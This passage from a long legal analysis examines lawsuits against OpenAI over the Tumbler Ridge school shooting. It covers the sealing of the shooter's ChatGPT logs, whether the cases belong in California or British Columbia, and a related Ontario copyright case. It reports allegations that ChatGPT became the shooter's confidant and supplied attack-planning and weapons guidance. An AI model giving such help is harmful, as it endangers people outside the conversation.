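The judge allowed narrow redactions that the plaintiffs requested. Conversations containing tactical advice or practical guidance on making weapons or explosives will stay sealed for now, as will some identifying information, according to Faisal. But the judge rejected the plaintiffs' request to hide some sexual content. The shooter had identified as a minor with mental health problems, and how ChatGPT responded to such a user is a central issue in the cases.

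Judge Corley set the release for 8 December. The Canadian Press reports that the order covers the documents except the logs about weapons and explosives, and gives the parties 14 days to discuss a narrow proposal for sealing those logs. According to Faisal, the plaintiffs are to file amended complaints on 8 December with long quotations from the chats. The parties then have until 10 December to discuss redactions to the complete logs and until 17 December to explain what they want to keep sealed. If Faisal is right, the public would see long quotations before the full logs.

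### Would a B.C. court have kept the chats secret?

B.C. courts would probably have refused OpenAI's request as well. Canadian court records are normally public, and a party that wants to seal them has to pass a three-part test, which the British Columbia Court of Appeal set out in a 2025 decision. The party must show that openness poses a serious risk to an important public interest, that no reasonable alternative can prevent that risk, and that the benefits of secrecy outweigh its harms.

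The test comes from *Sherman Estate v. Donovan* (2021). After the deaths of a wealthy Toronto couple drew intense publicity, the trustees of their estates wanted to seal the estate files to protect the family's privacy and safety. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously ruled against them, as the law firm McCarthy Tétrault explains. Privacy can justify sealing only in exceptional cases, mainly when disclosure would reveal information so intimate that it threatened someone's dignity. Some of the shooter's chats about mental health might qualify, but that would support redacting those passages, not all the logs.

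OpenAI's argument from B.C. privacy law might not have done much better in a B.C. court. In the 2025 case, a regulator of health professionals asked the Court of Appeal to seal material that a statute treated as confidential. The court accepted that complying with the statute was an important public interest but still refused to seal the material, according to Canadian Lawyer's *BC Court of Appeal denies sealing order sought by health professions regulator*.

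In August 2025, an Ontario judge granted OpenAI a partial sealing order for business information in a copyright case brought by newspapers and other media companies, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *Partial Sealing Order Issued*. Some of that information later appeared in the public court file by mistake, and lawyers for a B.C. class action obtained a copy. Canadian Lawyer's *Jackson v. OpenAI, Inc* reports that the judge ruled they couldn't use it, because OpenAI had acted quickly and nobody had yet relied on the information. That reasoning wouldn't help OpenAI much with the shooter's chats, since a national magazine had already published parts of them.

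In a B.C. case, the public might still have waited longer to read the chats. American complaints often quote evidence at length, but under Rule 3-7 of B.C.'s *Supreme Court Civil Rules*, parties must leave evidence out of their pleadings. They should summarise a conversation briefly unless its exact words matter. The families could argue that ChatGPT's exact words matter to the product claim, but they would have less reason to quote the chats in the negligence claim.

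B.C. also restricts what the families could do with the chats before using them in court. Anyone who receives evidence through discovery there is automatically bound to use it only for that case. The Supreme Court of Canada applied this rule in *Juman v. Doucette* (2008), a B.C. case about a childcare worker whom police suspected of injuring a toddler. It held that the other parties couldn't give her discovery evidence to the police without her consent or a court's permission, except in situations such as immediate and serious danger.

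US federal courts impose no such automatic promise, although companies usually get a judge to order confidentiality for sensitive documents. Even then, the Ninth Circuit held in *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003) that judges should generally let people with related lawsuits use the same evidence. That could help Edelson PC in a stalking case it filed against OpenAI in April. The plaintiff alleges that OpenAI's safety system flagged her former partner over mass-casualty weapons and that a human reviewer then restored his account. Records of how OpenAI's reviewers handled the Tumbler Ridge shooter could support her case.

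## Should the cases be heard in California or in British Columbia?

The families could lose everything they hoped to gain by suing in California if the court grants OpenAI's forum motion. The motion relies on forum non conveniens, which lets a court decline a case that a court elsewhere is better placed to hear. A US judge can't transfer a case to Canada, so Judge Corley would have to dismiss the suits, and the plaintiffs would have to start again in B.C. She could do so without first finding out who owns OpenAI OpCo, because the US Supreme Court held in *Sinochem v. Malaysia International Shipping* (2007) that a federal court may dismiss a case on this ground before deciding whether it has jurisdiction.

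### A warehouse fire and a plane crash

Judges still use the list of factors from *Gulf Oil v. Gilbert* (1947). Gilbert ran a warehouse in Lynchburg, Virginia, and alleged that Gulf Oil had delivered petrol so carelessly that the building burned down. He sued in New York because, his lawyers said, a claim for nearly $400,000 might "stagger the imagination" of a Lynchburg jury. The trial judge dismissed the case, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal.

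Some factors concern the parties: how easily they can get evidence, whether the court can compel unwilling witnesses, what it costs to bring willing ones, whether a jury could visit the scene, and whether the winner could enforce a judgment. Others concern the public: crowded courts, the burden on jurors with no connection to the dispute, the interest in deciding local disputes locally, and the difficulty of applying another place's law. The Court added that a plaintiff's choice of court should "rarely be disturbed" unless the balance strongly favours the defendant.

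*Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981) is closer to the Tumbler Ridge cases and less favourable to the families. A small plane crashed in the Scottish Highlands in 1976, killing the pilot and five passengers, all of them Scottish. The passengers' estates sued the American makers of the plane and its propellers in the United States. Their representative admitted choosing the United States because its law was more favourable. Scotland did not hold manufacturers strictly liable for defects, and it let relatives claim only for lost support and companionship. The trial judge dismissed the case so that it could be heard in Scotland, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal.

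The Court gave a foreign plaintiff's choice of court less weight than an American's because someone who sues at home has probably picked a convenient court, while someone who sues in another country probably had a different reason. San Francisco is an inconvenient place for a parent from Tumbler Ridge to attend a trial, and the families' lawyers have said publicly that the families sued there for better remedies.

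The Court also held that less favourable law abroad should ordinarily carry little weight. Plaintiffs usually pick the court whose law suits them best, so if less favourable law elsewhere were enough to prevent dismissal, judges could hardly ever dismiss a case. Judges would also have to compare two countries' laws in detail before deciding where the trial should be, which the doctrine is partly meant to avoid. The Court also worried about attracting even more foreign plaintiffs to American courts.

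The one exception is that a judge can give the difference substantial weight if the remedy abroad is so inadequate that it is "no remedy at all". The bereaved parents need that exception more than anyone else in the litigation.

### How has the Ninth Circuit applied these rules?

In the Ninth Circuit, OpenAI has to show that B.C. is an adequate alternative and that the private and public factors strongly favour a trial there. The appeals court called the doctrine "an exceptional tool to be employed sparingly" in *Ravelo Monegro v. Rosa* (2000). In that case, young baseball players from the Dominican Republic sued the San Francisco Giants and one of the team's scouts in the same San Francisco court, alleging that the scout had demanded sex and part of their signing bonuses. The trial judge dismissed the case so that it could be heard in the Dominican Republic. The Ninth Circuit reversed, noting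 that a foreign plaintiff's choice of court gets less deference but still gets some.

A year later, the court reached the opposite result in *Lueck v. Sundstrand* (2001), upholding the dismissal of a suit in Arizona. New Zealanders had sued the makers of a plane and of its ground-warning equipment after an Ansett New Zealand flight hit a hillside near Palmerston North in 1995. The records on design and manufacture were largely in North America, but those on the flight, the crew and the crash were in New Zealand. The court noted that the parties controlled the American evidence and could take it to New Zealand, but a judge in Arizona could not compel much of the New Zealand evidence.

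*Carijano v. Occidental* (2011) is the families' best precedent. Members of the Achuar, an indigenous people in the Peruvian Amazon, sued the oil company Occidental over decades of pollution. They sued in Los Angeles, where Occidental then had its headquarters, and Amazon Watch, a Californian environmental group, joined them as a plaintiff. The trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that it should be heard in Peru. The Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal even though the harm was in Peru, partly because the claims depended on what Occidental's managers in Los Angeles had known and decided.

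The families can describe their negligence claim in almost the same way, with San Francisco in place of Los Angeles. But the court in *Carijano* also criticised the trial judge for giving too little weight to a Californian plaintiff's choice of court. That plaintiff was the environmental group Amazon Watch, and the known Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are Canadian. OpenAI will say that without Amazon Watch, *Carijano* might have been dismissed, as *Lueck* was. That is possible, but the court's reasoning about the managers in Los Angeles didn't depend on who was suing.

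### Could the plaintiffs sue OpenAI in B.C.?

An alternative court must have jurisdiction over the defendants. Defendants who want a case heard elsewhere usually meet this requirement by promising to accept the other court's jurisdiction, and both OpenAI and Altman would have to do so.

B.C. courts may have jurisdiction over OpenAI even without the promise. The shooter used ChatGPT in B.C., and the harm happened there. *Connections Matter* (2026), by the law firm Blakes, reports that the province's Court of Appeal has confirmed in two decisions that B.C. courts have power over foreign companies that do business online with British Columbians. One decision held that B.C.'s privacy law applied to Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company. The other, about Airbnb, was more cautious and held that a foreign company's relationship with other defendants is not enough by itself to establish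 jurisdiction. OpenAI's connection to B.C. is more direct, since it supplied the chatbot to the shooter.

The families can't easily argue that B.C. courts are closed to them, because Maya Gebala's parents sued there before they sued in California. Awkwardly for OpenAI, the company argued in Ontario that a copyright case brought by Canadian publishers belonged in a US court, and it lost its appeal in November, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026).

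### Is a claim for funeral costs "no remedy at all"?

The individual plaintiffs' point about funeral costs, which McIntyre reports, fairly describes what parents who lost a child would get in B.C., but it is probably not enough to meet *Piper*'s exception.

The plaintiffs in *Lueck* couldn't sue for compensation in New Zealand at all, because the country replaced most injury lawsuits with a public no-fault scheme in the 1970s. The Ninth Circuit held that payments from the scheme were a remedy, so New Zealand was an adequate forum. It asked only whether there was some remedy, not whether it was generous. Parents in B.C. can sue and recover something, and the province also has a fund that helps victims of crime and their immediate families with costs such as counselling and funerals. The families could reply that New Zealand's scheme was a considered replacement for lawsuits and paid real benefits,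 whereas B.C. puts almost no value on a child's companionship, but the Ninth Circuit's test would count against that argument.

*Gonzalez v. Chrysler* (2002), from the federal appeals court in New Orleans, is even closer. A three-year-old boy died in Mexico when the airbag in his family's Chrysler went off. Mexican law limited damages for a child's death to about US$2,500, calculated as 730 days' pay at the minimum wage. The father argued that nobody could afford to sue Chrysler for that amount, so Mexico offered no real remedy. The court accepted that the lawsuit made no economic sense there but still held that Mexico was an adequate place to sue. It thought it would be "patronizing" for an American court to condemn how Mexico chose to compensate its own people.

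The bereaved parents make the same argument about the cost of a lawsuit as the Gonzalez family did, but the C$15,000 they could recover for a funeral is several times what that family could have recovered. Judge Corley must follow *Lueck* but not the New Orleans decision in *Gonzalez*, and both decisions support the same conclusion.

Courts have found a foreign remedy inadequate in more extreme cases. In *Nemariam v. Ethiopia* (2003), an Eritrean woman sued over property that Ethiopia had allegedly taken. The alternative was an international claims commission that would pay any award to her government, which could have used the money to settle other claims. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the commission wasn't an adequate forum, because she might win and receive nothing. In B.C., damages would go directly to the parents, even if the amount was small.

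The argument doesn't help most of the other plaintiffs, because an injured child, a widower such as Mark Stacey, and the students and teachers could all claim more than funeral costs in B.C. If Judge Corley accepted it for the bereaved parents alone, she would have grounds to keep only a handful of the 41 suits and would need another reason to keep the rest. More probably, she would treat B.C. as an adequate forum for all of them.

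The families would do better to use the same facts to argue that, if the other factors are closely balanced, the judge should consider what dismissal would do to the parents. They can't call B.C. inadequate, but OpenAI still has to show that those factors strongly favour B.C., and nothing in *Piper* forbids this argument. It would probably help only a little, because the Supreme Court said that less favourable law should not ordinarily carry even substantial weight.

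### Where are the witnesses?

In its forum motion, according to MLex, OpenAI says that the victims, the shooter, the law-enforcement officers, the mental-health providers and the school officials are in B.C., as is much of the evidence about what caused the shooting. This list supports hearing the cases in B.C. less than it seems to. Most of the surviving victims are plaintiffs who chose to sue in San Francisco and have to testify there to win. The shooter is dead. The school district is suing OpenAI in the same court, so OpenAI can question its officials and demand its records.

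That leaves the police and the people who treated the shooter, who matter a great deal. To win on negligence, the plaintiffs have to show both that OpenAI should have called the RCMP and that a call would probably have prevented the shooting. The province's complaint, quoted by Weichel, alleges that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." Nobody in San Francisco can say whether officers would have visited the home, whether they could have taken away any guns, or whether the shooter would have found others in the eight months before the attack.

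The individual plaintiffs answered on 5 November that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account was based in California. McIntyre reports that they say two OpenAI employees thought the shooter posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The thirty plaintiffs who filed in September, whose complaints Bond covered, accuse executives of putting the company's public image first, and the evidence about that is also at OpenAI.

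In *Lueck*, the Ninth Circuit told judges to weigh the importance of the witnesses rather than their number. Each side therefore has an incentive to argue that the main disputes are about events in the place where it wants the trial. OpenAI has a decent argument that those disputes are about B.C., because the parties already agree on much of the account's history and a trial might be largely about what happened there afterwards.

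But the most damaging allegation, that senior people overruled the reviewers, is still disputed, and the evidence on it is at OpenAI. For the product claim, the company also has the chat records and employs or used to employ the people who built the model.

*Piper* shows why the families can't rely on this alone. The plane and its propellers had been designed and made in the United States, so American witnesses and records mattered in that case too. But the parties mainly disagreed about whether the propeller or an inexperienced pilot had caused the crash, and the evidence on the pilot was in Britain. The Tumbler Ridge case has a stronger connection to the American court, because the families accuse OpenAI of making a decision about this particular user after staff had read the chats, whereas Piper's engineers had never heard of the pilot.

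### Who can compel the witnesses to testify?

OpenAI's strongest practical point is that a California court can't subpoena a Canadian in Canada. A federal trial subpoena generally covers only people within 100 miles of the courthouse or, in some circumstances, elsewhere in the same state. A separate statute covers Americans living abroad, but not foreigners. Judge Corley therefore couldn't directly compel a Mountie or a psychiatrist in northern B.C. to come and testify.

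She could ask a Canadian court for help. The usual method is a letter of request, in which one court asks another to take evidence on its behalf. The process has several steps:

1. The party that wants the evidence asks Judge Corley to sign the letter, which names the witness and the subjects of the questions.
2. A lawyer in B.C. takes the letter to the B.C. Supreme Court and asks for an order to enforce it.
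3. The B.C. judge checks that the evidence is relevant and necessary, that the party can't get it some other way, and that the request isn't too burdensome or contrary to Canadian public policy.
4. The witness answers questions under oath in B.C., normally on video, and the jury in San Francisco watches the recording.

Many countries have simplified this process by joining the Hague Evidence Convention, a 1970 treaty. Canada has not joined, so the request depends on Canadian statutes and on the courts' considerable willingness to help each other. In *Zingre v. The Queen* (1981), which concerned a Swiss request for evidence from Manitoba, the Supreme Court of Canada said that courts should honour foreign requests unless they conflict with public policy or harm Canada's sovereignty.

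The exceptions could matter for police evidence. In *Gulf Oil v. Gulf Canada* (1980), the same court refused an American request for documents about an alleged uranium cartel because the Canadian government had passed regulations to keep them secret. No such regulation exists for Tumbler Ridge, but the RCMP might object that questions from OpenAI's lawyers would interfere with its investigation. A B.C. judge would probably give that objection serious weight during the investigation and less after it ended.

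OpenAI can fairly complain that a recording is a poor substitute for a live witness. In *Gilbert*, the Supreme Court thought that trying a case on depositions would satisfy neither the court nor the jury. Video has since reduced that problem. Federal judges can also let a willing witness testify live from another place if there is good reason, and the fact that the shooting happened in another country seems to be one.

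In *Carijano*, however, the Ninth Circuit cared more about whether witnesses would refuse to testify than about whether a subpoena could reach them. A witness who will come voluntarily doesn't need a subpoena, and Occidental had not shown that any of its witnesses was unwilling. The premier, David Eby, has said that the plaintiffs have the provincial government's full support, according to The Canadian Press. Provincial employees can therefore expect encouragement to testify, at least when the families call them. They may be less willing to help OpenAI, which would ask whether their own mistakes contributed to the deaths.

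Moving the cases to British Columbia would create the opposite problem. OpenAI could bring its current employees to a B.C. court, and Judge Corley could make it promise to do so before she dismissed the cases. But the court in *Lueck* assumed that the defendants controlled the American evidence, and OpenAI doesn't control an investigator who has quit. The families would have to seek that investigator's testimony under section 1782 and play recordings of it at trial.

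Each side could get most of the evidence it needed in either place, with some expense and delay. OpenAI is probably right that a B.C. court could get the police and medical evidence more easily. But the plaintiffs have to prove what the RCMP would have done, so not having that evidence in San Francisco is likely to hurt them at least as much as OpenAI, a risk they accepted by suing there.

### Documents and travel

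Documents are less of a problem than witnesses. OpenAI's documents are electronic, so it could produce them in Vancouver as easily as in San Francisco. The injured plaintiffs control their own medical and school records and can't refuse to release the relevant ones while they claim damages.

Because the province chose to sue in San Francisco, OpenAI can also use US discovery to ask for the province's own records on mental-health services, schools and policing. The province might say that a regional health authority or the RCMP controls some of the files, and it could be right. The RCMP is a federal force that polices most of B.C. under contract. OpenAI would need a letter of request or the RCMP's cooperation to get files that either body controls, and to get the shooter's devices if the police have them.

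Travel adds little to either side's argument. Tumbler Ridge is more than 1,000 kilometres by road from Vancouver, so most witnesses would have to travel far for a trial there or in California. A court could sit much nearer, in Dawson Creek for example, but OpenAI would then have to fly its people and experts to a small city in northern B.C. Under *Gilbert*, courts also consider whether a jury could visit the scene, but no jury will now see the school as it was. Weichel reported in September that its demolition had begun over the summer.

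### Could OpenAI bring in the police, the schools and the health services?

OpenAI wants to share the blame with the B.C. institutions it lists in the motions Weichel quoted. A defendant in federal court can normally bring in others who may have to pay part of a judgment, but only if the court has power over them. A California court has no power over a doctor or school counsellor who worked only in B.C.

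Canadian public bodies have an extra defence because a 1976 US law generally makes foreign governments immune from suit in American courts. The law's exception for deaths and injuries covers only harm that happens in the United States. The RCMP is part of the Canadian government, so OpenAI couldn't bring it into the California case.

The Supreme Court considered this kind of problem serious in *Piper*. The American manufacturers couldn't bring the pilot's estate, the plane's owner or the charter company into the Pennsylvania court. If they lost, they would have needed a second case in Scotland to recover a share of the damages. The Court said that this difficulty and the location of evidence in Britain were together enough to support dismissal. This part of *Piper* probably helps OpenAI most.

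Proposition 51 reduces the problem for noneconomic damages, because a jury can assign part of the blame to people who are not in the case. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992) that a jury can do this even when the absent person is immune from suit. A 15-year-old farm worker had hurt his arm in a grape harvester, and the machine's maker could blame the worker's employer, whom he couldn't sue. OpenAI could likewise blame the police, but it would first have to prove that they were legally at fault.

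OpenAI would still owe the full economic damages, which were C$9.6 million in the earlier example of the injured child, even if a San Francisco jury blamed it for a quarter of the harm and the police for another quarter. After paying, it would have to try to recover part of the money in B.C. A single B.C. trial could decide everyone's share. The problem is very small in the suits by parents whose economic loss is mainly the cost of a funeral.

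The province's suit has weakened one of OpenAI's better arguments for leaving California. OpenAI could never have brought the province or the school district to court in San Francisco itself, but by suing there, both opened themselves to counterclaims. If the school ignored warnings, OpenAI can raise that in the district's case. It may even be able to counterclaim against the province over any police negligence, because B.C.'s Police Act generally makes the province liable for negligence by RCMP officers who serve as its provincial police. Those counterclaims would be part of the public bodies' suits, not the families', but Judge Corley could coordinate the two sets of cases.

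### Whose interest is stronger?

In its forum motion, OpenAI contrasts B.C.'s interest in a local tragedy with California's "generalized interest" in cases against companies based there. It adds, in a passage MLex quotes, that the suits "will overlap with Canada's ongoing examination of its own institutions and policy choices". The suits and that examination could produce conflicting findings about the same police officers, and it would be strange for jurors in San Francisco to decide whether B.C. regulates guns properly.

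B.C. clearly has a strong interest in the case. In *Lueck*, the Ninth Circuit called New Zealand's interest extremely high because the crash involved a New Zealand airline and passengers and drew so much attention there. The Tumbler Ridge shooting is at least as important to B.C. But the lawsuits overlap less with Canadian inquiries than OpenAI suggests. An inquiry into schools and policing can't award damages, and it would have limited power to question people in San Francisco about why they didn't call the police.

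California's interest is harder to assess. In *Piper*, the US Supreme Court thought that trying the case in America would add only a little to the deterrence of American manufacturers, which weakens the families' argument. The California Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991). Norwegian and Swedish families had sued a Californian company in state court over artificial heart valves designed and made in California. The court upheld an order putting the cases on hold so that the families could sue at home. It thought that lawsuits by American patients already gave the company enough reason to be careful. *Stangvik* doesn't bind a federal judge on this question, but it suggests that the Tumbler Ridge families would not have had a much better chance of keeping their cases in California if they had sued in state court.

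OpenAI can use the same reasoning. It already faces American suits over ChatGPT, including the Raine and Adams cases and one brought by Florida. It can argue that if those suits make it more careful, 41 Canadian ones would add little to that effect.

The families could say much more about calling the police. Most people who use ChatGPT live outside the United States. If only Americans could sue in California, OpenAI would have less reason to report a dangerous user in Canada than one in California, even though the same staff in San Francisco might be reading both users' chats. Under *Carijano*, California also has a significant interest in giving people a court when the state's own companies harm them, which is more specific than the "generalized" interest OpenAI describes. A judge in San Francisco must give *Carijano* more weight than *Stangvik*.

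The complaints are about what a company in San Francisco must do when its staff find a threat, which is a local question for San Francisco. OpenAI's defence is partly about whether B.C.'s police and doctors did enough, and that question is local to B.C. Courts usually begin with the plaintiffs' theory when they decide what a case is about, which gives the families a small advantage. Judge Corley may not need to decide which government has the stronger interest in the cases.

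### What does it mean that the province sued in California?

OpenAI told the court that B.C.'s interest in understanding the tragedy "far outweighs" California's, but the province chose the same court for its own suit.

This is embarrassing for OpenAI and has some legal force. Courts weigh local interests partly to avoid intruding on another government's affairs, and it is hard to see an intrusion when that government has asked the American court to decide the dispute. In a September statement, the Government of British Columbia (2026) said it was exploring "all available legal options" to hold OpenAI "and its decision-makers" accountable. The province seems to care more about getting answers and money from OpenAI than about keeping a lawsuit over its schools and police in its own courts.

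Judge Corley may treat the forum motion as skeptically as she treated OpenAI's privacy argument in her sealing order, which The Canadian Press covered. She was unimpressed that OpenAI relied on B.C. privacy law when nobody from B.C. had joined its argument. A San Francisco company isn't in a strong position to assert B.C.'s interests against B.C.'s wishes. But sealing and forum non conveniens have different legal tests, so the order is only a hint of how she might rule on the motion.

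The litigation over the Bhopal disaster shows that a government's choice doesn't decide where a case is heard. In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killing more than 2,000 people by the early official count. The Indian government passed a law that let it represent the victims, and in 1985 it sued the plant's American parent company, Union Carbide, in New York, arguing that India's own courts were not equipped for such a case. Judge John Keenan dismissed the American cases in 1986, with conditions, because he thought that India's courts were capable and that India's interest in the disaster was far greater than America's. An appeals court upheld most of his order the next year.

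That ruling comes from New York and concerned very different facts. Indians ran the plant, through a company in which Union Carbide held just over half the shares, and most of the records and witnesses were in India. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say the critical decision was made near the courthouse. If Judge Corley accepts that the cases are about that decision, *Bhopal* will be easy to distinguish.

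The province also may not speak for everyone in B.C. It is a litigant seeking money for rebuilding, and it may prefer a trial about OpenAI's conduct to one about its own policing and health services. Canada's federal government, which runs the RCMP, is not a plaintiff. The public in B.C. could therefore have an interest in a full public trial at home that the province doesn't share.

The province's suit matters most because it could force OpenAI to defend the same decision in two countries, with the same employees as witnesses. The forum motions that the press described predate that suit. If OpenAI won them but the province's case stayed in San Francisco, moving the families' cases would lose much of its convenience. OpenAI therefore needs Judge Corley to send the province's case away too, which would mean telling a Canadian government that its interests require it to sue somewhere else.

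### The burden on the court and the jury

The Ninth Circuit asks whether the plaintiffs would get to trial faster elsewhere, and doesn't treat a busy court as a reason to dismiss by itself. Forty-one suits are a lot of work for one judge, but the B.C. Supreme Court would receive the same 41 and have to start from the beginning. Judge Corley has already studied the chats closely enough to decide which passages the public can read, so sending the cases to B.C. when she rules on the forum motion would probably delay them.

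*Gilbert* says that jury duty shouldn't fall on a community with no connection to the dispute. San Francisco is connected to this one because its jurors would be judging a large local employer's decision about when to call the police, and the outcome could affect people in California whom other ChatGPT users threaten. Jurors in B.C. have a much closer connection to the victims, but few of the roughly 2,400 people in Tumbler Ridge could judge these cases impartially. A B.C. trial might well have no jury.

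OpenAI's argument for dismissal would also be stronger if Judge Corley decided that B.C. law governed most issues, because a B.C. judge knows that law better. But federal judges apply foreign law fairly often, and Canadian law is in English, comes from a similar legal tradition and is easy to research. The Supreme Court said in *Piper* that the need to apply foreign law favours dismissal but isn't enough on its own.

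A judgment would be easier to enforce if it came from a California court, because OpenAI has its headquarters there and the families would not need a second court to recognise it. This matters less for money, which OpenAI is large enough to pay wherever it loses, than for the order the families want on how the company handles threats. A San Francisco judge can supervise changes at the company's office in the city. A B.C. judge could make a similar order, but California's statute on recognising foreign judgments covers only money judgments, so it would not help the families enforce that order.

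### Has Judge Corley decided?

Press reports up to 5 December 2026 mention no hearing or ruling on the forum motion, and the sealing order of 3 December did not decide where the cases should be heard.

OpenAI's motion of 18 November complicates its position. The company had already asked for a B.C. court, so it has not given up the forum motion. But it is now asking a California judge to decide whether it had a duty to warn, the most important legal question in the cases, while arguing that B.C. judges are better placed to decide it. She could rule on the forum first and leave the duty to warn to a Canadian judge, or she could decide the duty question herself, which would make a later dismissal in favour of B.C. look wasteful.

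The amended complaints due on 8 December could delay the judge further. An amended complaint normally replaces the original, so OpenAI might have to file its motions again or ask her to apply them to the new version. The arguments about where the cases should be heard would hardly change.

The families seem to have a slight advantage. Foreigners who were injured in their own country have a weaker claim to a US court, and a Canadian court is as good an alternative as OpenAI could offer. But OpenAI has to show that the factors strongly favour B.C., and they don't seem to, because the alleged decision was made in San Francisco and the province itself has sued there. The families' advantage is greatest on the negligence claim. If the amended complaints focus more on how the chats affected the shooter, OpenAI will have a better argument that the important evidence is in B.C.

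Judge Corley has wide discretion, and the Ninth Circuit would overturn her only for a clear mistake of law or judgment, like the one it found in *Carijano*. The families could appeal a dismissal right away, but OpenAI generally couldn't appeal a refusal to dismiss until the end of the case, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Cauwenberghe v. Biard* (1988) that there is no right to appeal such a refusal immediately. OpenAI would need permission from both Judge Corley and the Ninth Circuit to appeal sooner, and its staff would have to start answering questions under oath in the meantime.

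## What would happen if the cases were sent to British Columbia?

If Judge Corley granted the forum motion, the plaintiffs would have to file new claims in the B.C. Supreme Court, the province's main trial court. One family has already sued there, and the new claims would probably be similar.

### The suit of March 2026

The plaintiffs were Maya Gebala, her sister Dahlia and their mother, Cia Edmonds, although some reports described the plaintiffs as Maya's parents. Western Standard lists five OpenAI entities as defendants: the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI GP, OpenAI Group PBC, OpenAI Holdings and OpenAI OpCo. Its list doesn't include Altman.

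They accused OpenAI of negligence. According to CTV News, they alleged that about 12 employees had seen an imminent risk of serious harm in the shooter's posts and recommended calling the police, but that the company's leaders had "rebuffed" them. McIntyre reports that the plaintiffs in California now say two employees who reviewed the account made that recommendation. Both numbers could be right, since more people may have joined the discussion than reviewed the account, but OpenAI's lawyers would ask about the difference.

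In the rest of the claim, the family alleged that ChatGPT had become the shooter's confidant and supplied information for planning an attack. Mach adds that they accused OpenAI of putting user engagement ahead of safety and releasing the chatbot without enough testing.

Their lawyers also argued that OpenAI owed a duty to people it had never dealt with, because ChatGPT had acted as a "pseudo-therapist" and OpenAI had helped create the danger. They said this made it a case of misfeasance (doing harm) and not just of failing to help.

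The family soon withdrew the suit, apparently before any B.C. judge had considered those arguments, and sued in California in April. They could return to B.C. court, because its rules generally let a plaintiff who drops a case early file it again.

New B.C. claims would be narrower than the California complaints. The plaintiffs couldn't sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. And because B.C. doesn't hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, they would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless in designing ChatGPT.

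### Would a B.C. court have power over OpenAI?

Under B.C.'s *Court Jurisdiction and Proceedings Transfer Act*, a B.C. court has personal jurisdiction ("territorial competence" in the Act) if the defendant is ordinarily resident in the province, if the defendant accepts the court's authority, or if the facts of the case have a real and substantial connection to B.C. The Act presumes such a connection when the case concerns a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence) committed in B.C. or a business carried on there.

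OpenAI could argue that any wrong took place in San Francisco, but the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a similar argument in *Moran v. Pyle National* (1973). An electrician in Saskatchewan had died while removing a light bulb made in Ontario by a company with no office or property in Saskatchewan. The court held that the tort occurred in Saskatchewan, because a company that sends its products into another province should expect a careless mistake to hurt people there. This reasoning fits the claim about ChatGPT's design very well. It fits the claim about the failure to call the police slightly less well, although that claim also concerns deaths and injuries in B.C.

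The same view of where a wrong occurs would reduce the damages the plaintiffs could recover. Under *Tolofson v. Jensen* (1994), Canadian courts apply the law of the place where the wrong occurred, so a B.C. judge would almost certainly apply B.C.'s limits on damages.

Even if a B.C. court has jurisdiction, section 11 of the Act lets the judge decline the case if a court elsewhere is more appropriate. McMillan's *British Columbia Lawsuit by Guatemalan Plaintiffs Against Tahoe Resources Inc. Stayed* describes how one judge did so in 2015. Seven Guatemalans had sued Tahoe, a mining company that McMillan represented, over injuries they blamed on security staff outside its mine. The judge decided that Guatemala was clearly the better place for the case.

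The B.C. Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2017, partly because it doubted that the plaintiffs would get a fair hearing in Guatemala. Like the Tumbler Ridge families, the plaintiffs were foreigners suing a company in its home jurisdiction over violence in their own country. Nobody doubts the fairness of B.C.'s courts in the same way, so the case won't help the families much in San Francisco. But a B.C. judge would have very little reason to turn away B.C. residents whom an American court had just told to sue at home.

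### Why did OpenAI ask for a US court in the Ontario case?

OpenAI has argued in another Canadian case that a US court should hear the case. In late 2024, several news organisations, including the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail, Postmedia, the CBC and The Canadian Press, sued it in Ontario, alleging that it copied their articles to train its models. They are suing for copyright infringement, getting around technical protections, breach of contract and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at someone else's expense).

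OpenAI said its companies were American and shouldn't have to litigate in Ontario, according to Mondaq. It also argued that the alleged conduct took place outside Canada, according to the Vancouver law firm behind rbs.ca. If the judge found she had jurisdiction anyway, OpenAI wanted her to decline the case under forum non conveniens.

In November 2025 Justice Kimmel of the Ontario Superior Court refused, in *Toronto Star v. OpenAI* (2025 ONSC 6217). Ontario has no equivalent of B.C.'s Act, so she used the similar test from *Club Resorts v. Van Breda* (2012), in which the Supreme Court of Canada listed connections that normally give a court jurisdiction. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, says she found three:

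- OpenAI carried on business in Ontario, where it collected data from websites, advertised and served users.
- The publishers had a good arguable case that some of the copying had happened in Ontario.
- The publishers' website terms were arguably contracts made in Ontario, which OpenAI had allegedly broken.

She dismissed the claims against four OpenAI companies but kept those against six others. The six, which the publishers' lawyers name in *Canadian News Media Companies v OpenAI (Jurisdiction Motion)*, include OpenAI OpCo and OpenAI Holdings, both of which the Gebala family had sued in B.C. She didn't decide whether OpenAI had infringed anyone's copyright, and OpenAI can still argue that Canada's copyright statute doesn't cover what it did abroad.

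Sookman criticises parts of the ruling, including Justice Kimmel's reliance on purely online activity. In his view, later Supreme Court of Canada decisions require a company to have a physical presence in a place to carry on business there. That objection would not help OpenAI much in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because the plaintiffs could rely on a tort committed in B.C. instead. The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal of the ruling on 13 November 2026, according to The Canadian Press. OpenAI has 60 days to ask the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the case.

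The Canadian publishers' case differs a lot from the families' cases, so OpenAI is not necessarily being hypocritical in wanting the publishers to sue in the United States and the families to sue in Canada. The publishers' case is mainly about how OpenAI gathered data and trained its models, and the company holds much of the evidence. That case doesn't require police officers or doctors in Ontario to testify about what they would have done. OpenAI's forum motion in the families' cases relies heavily on witnesses of that kind, MLex reports. OpenAI also disputed the Ontario court's power over it in the publishers' case, whereas in San Francisco it argues only that B.C. is a better place for the trial.

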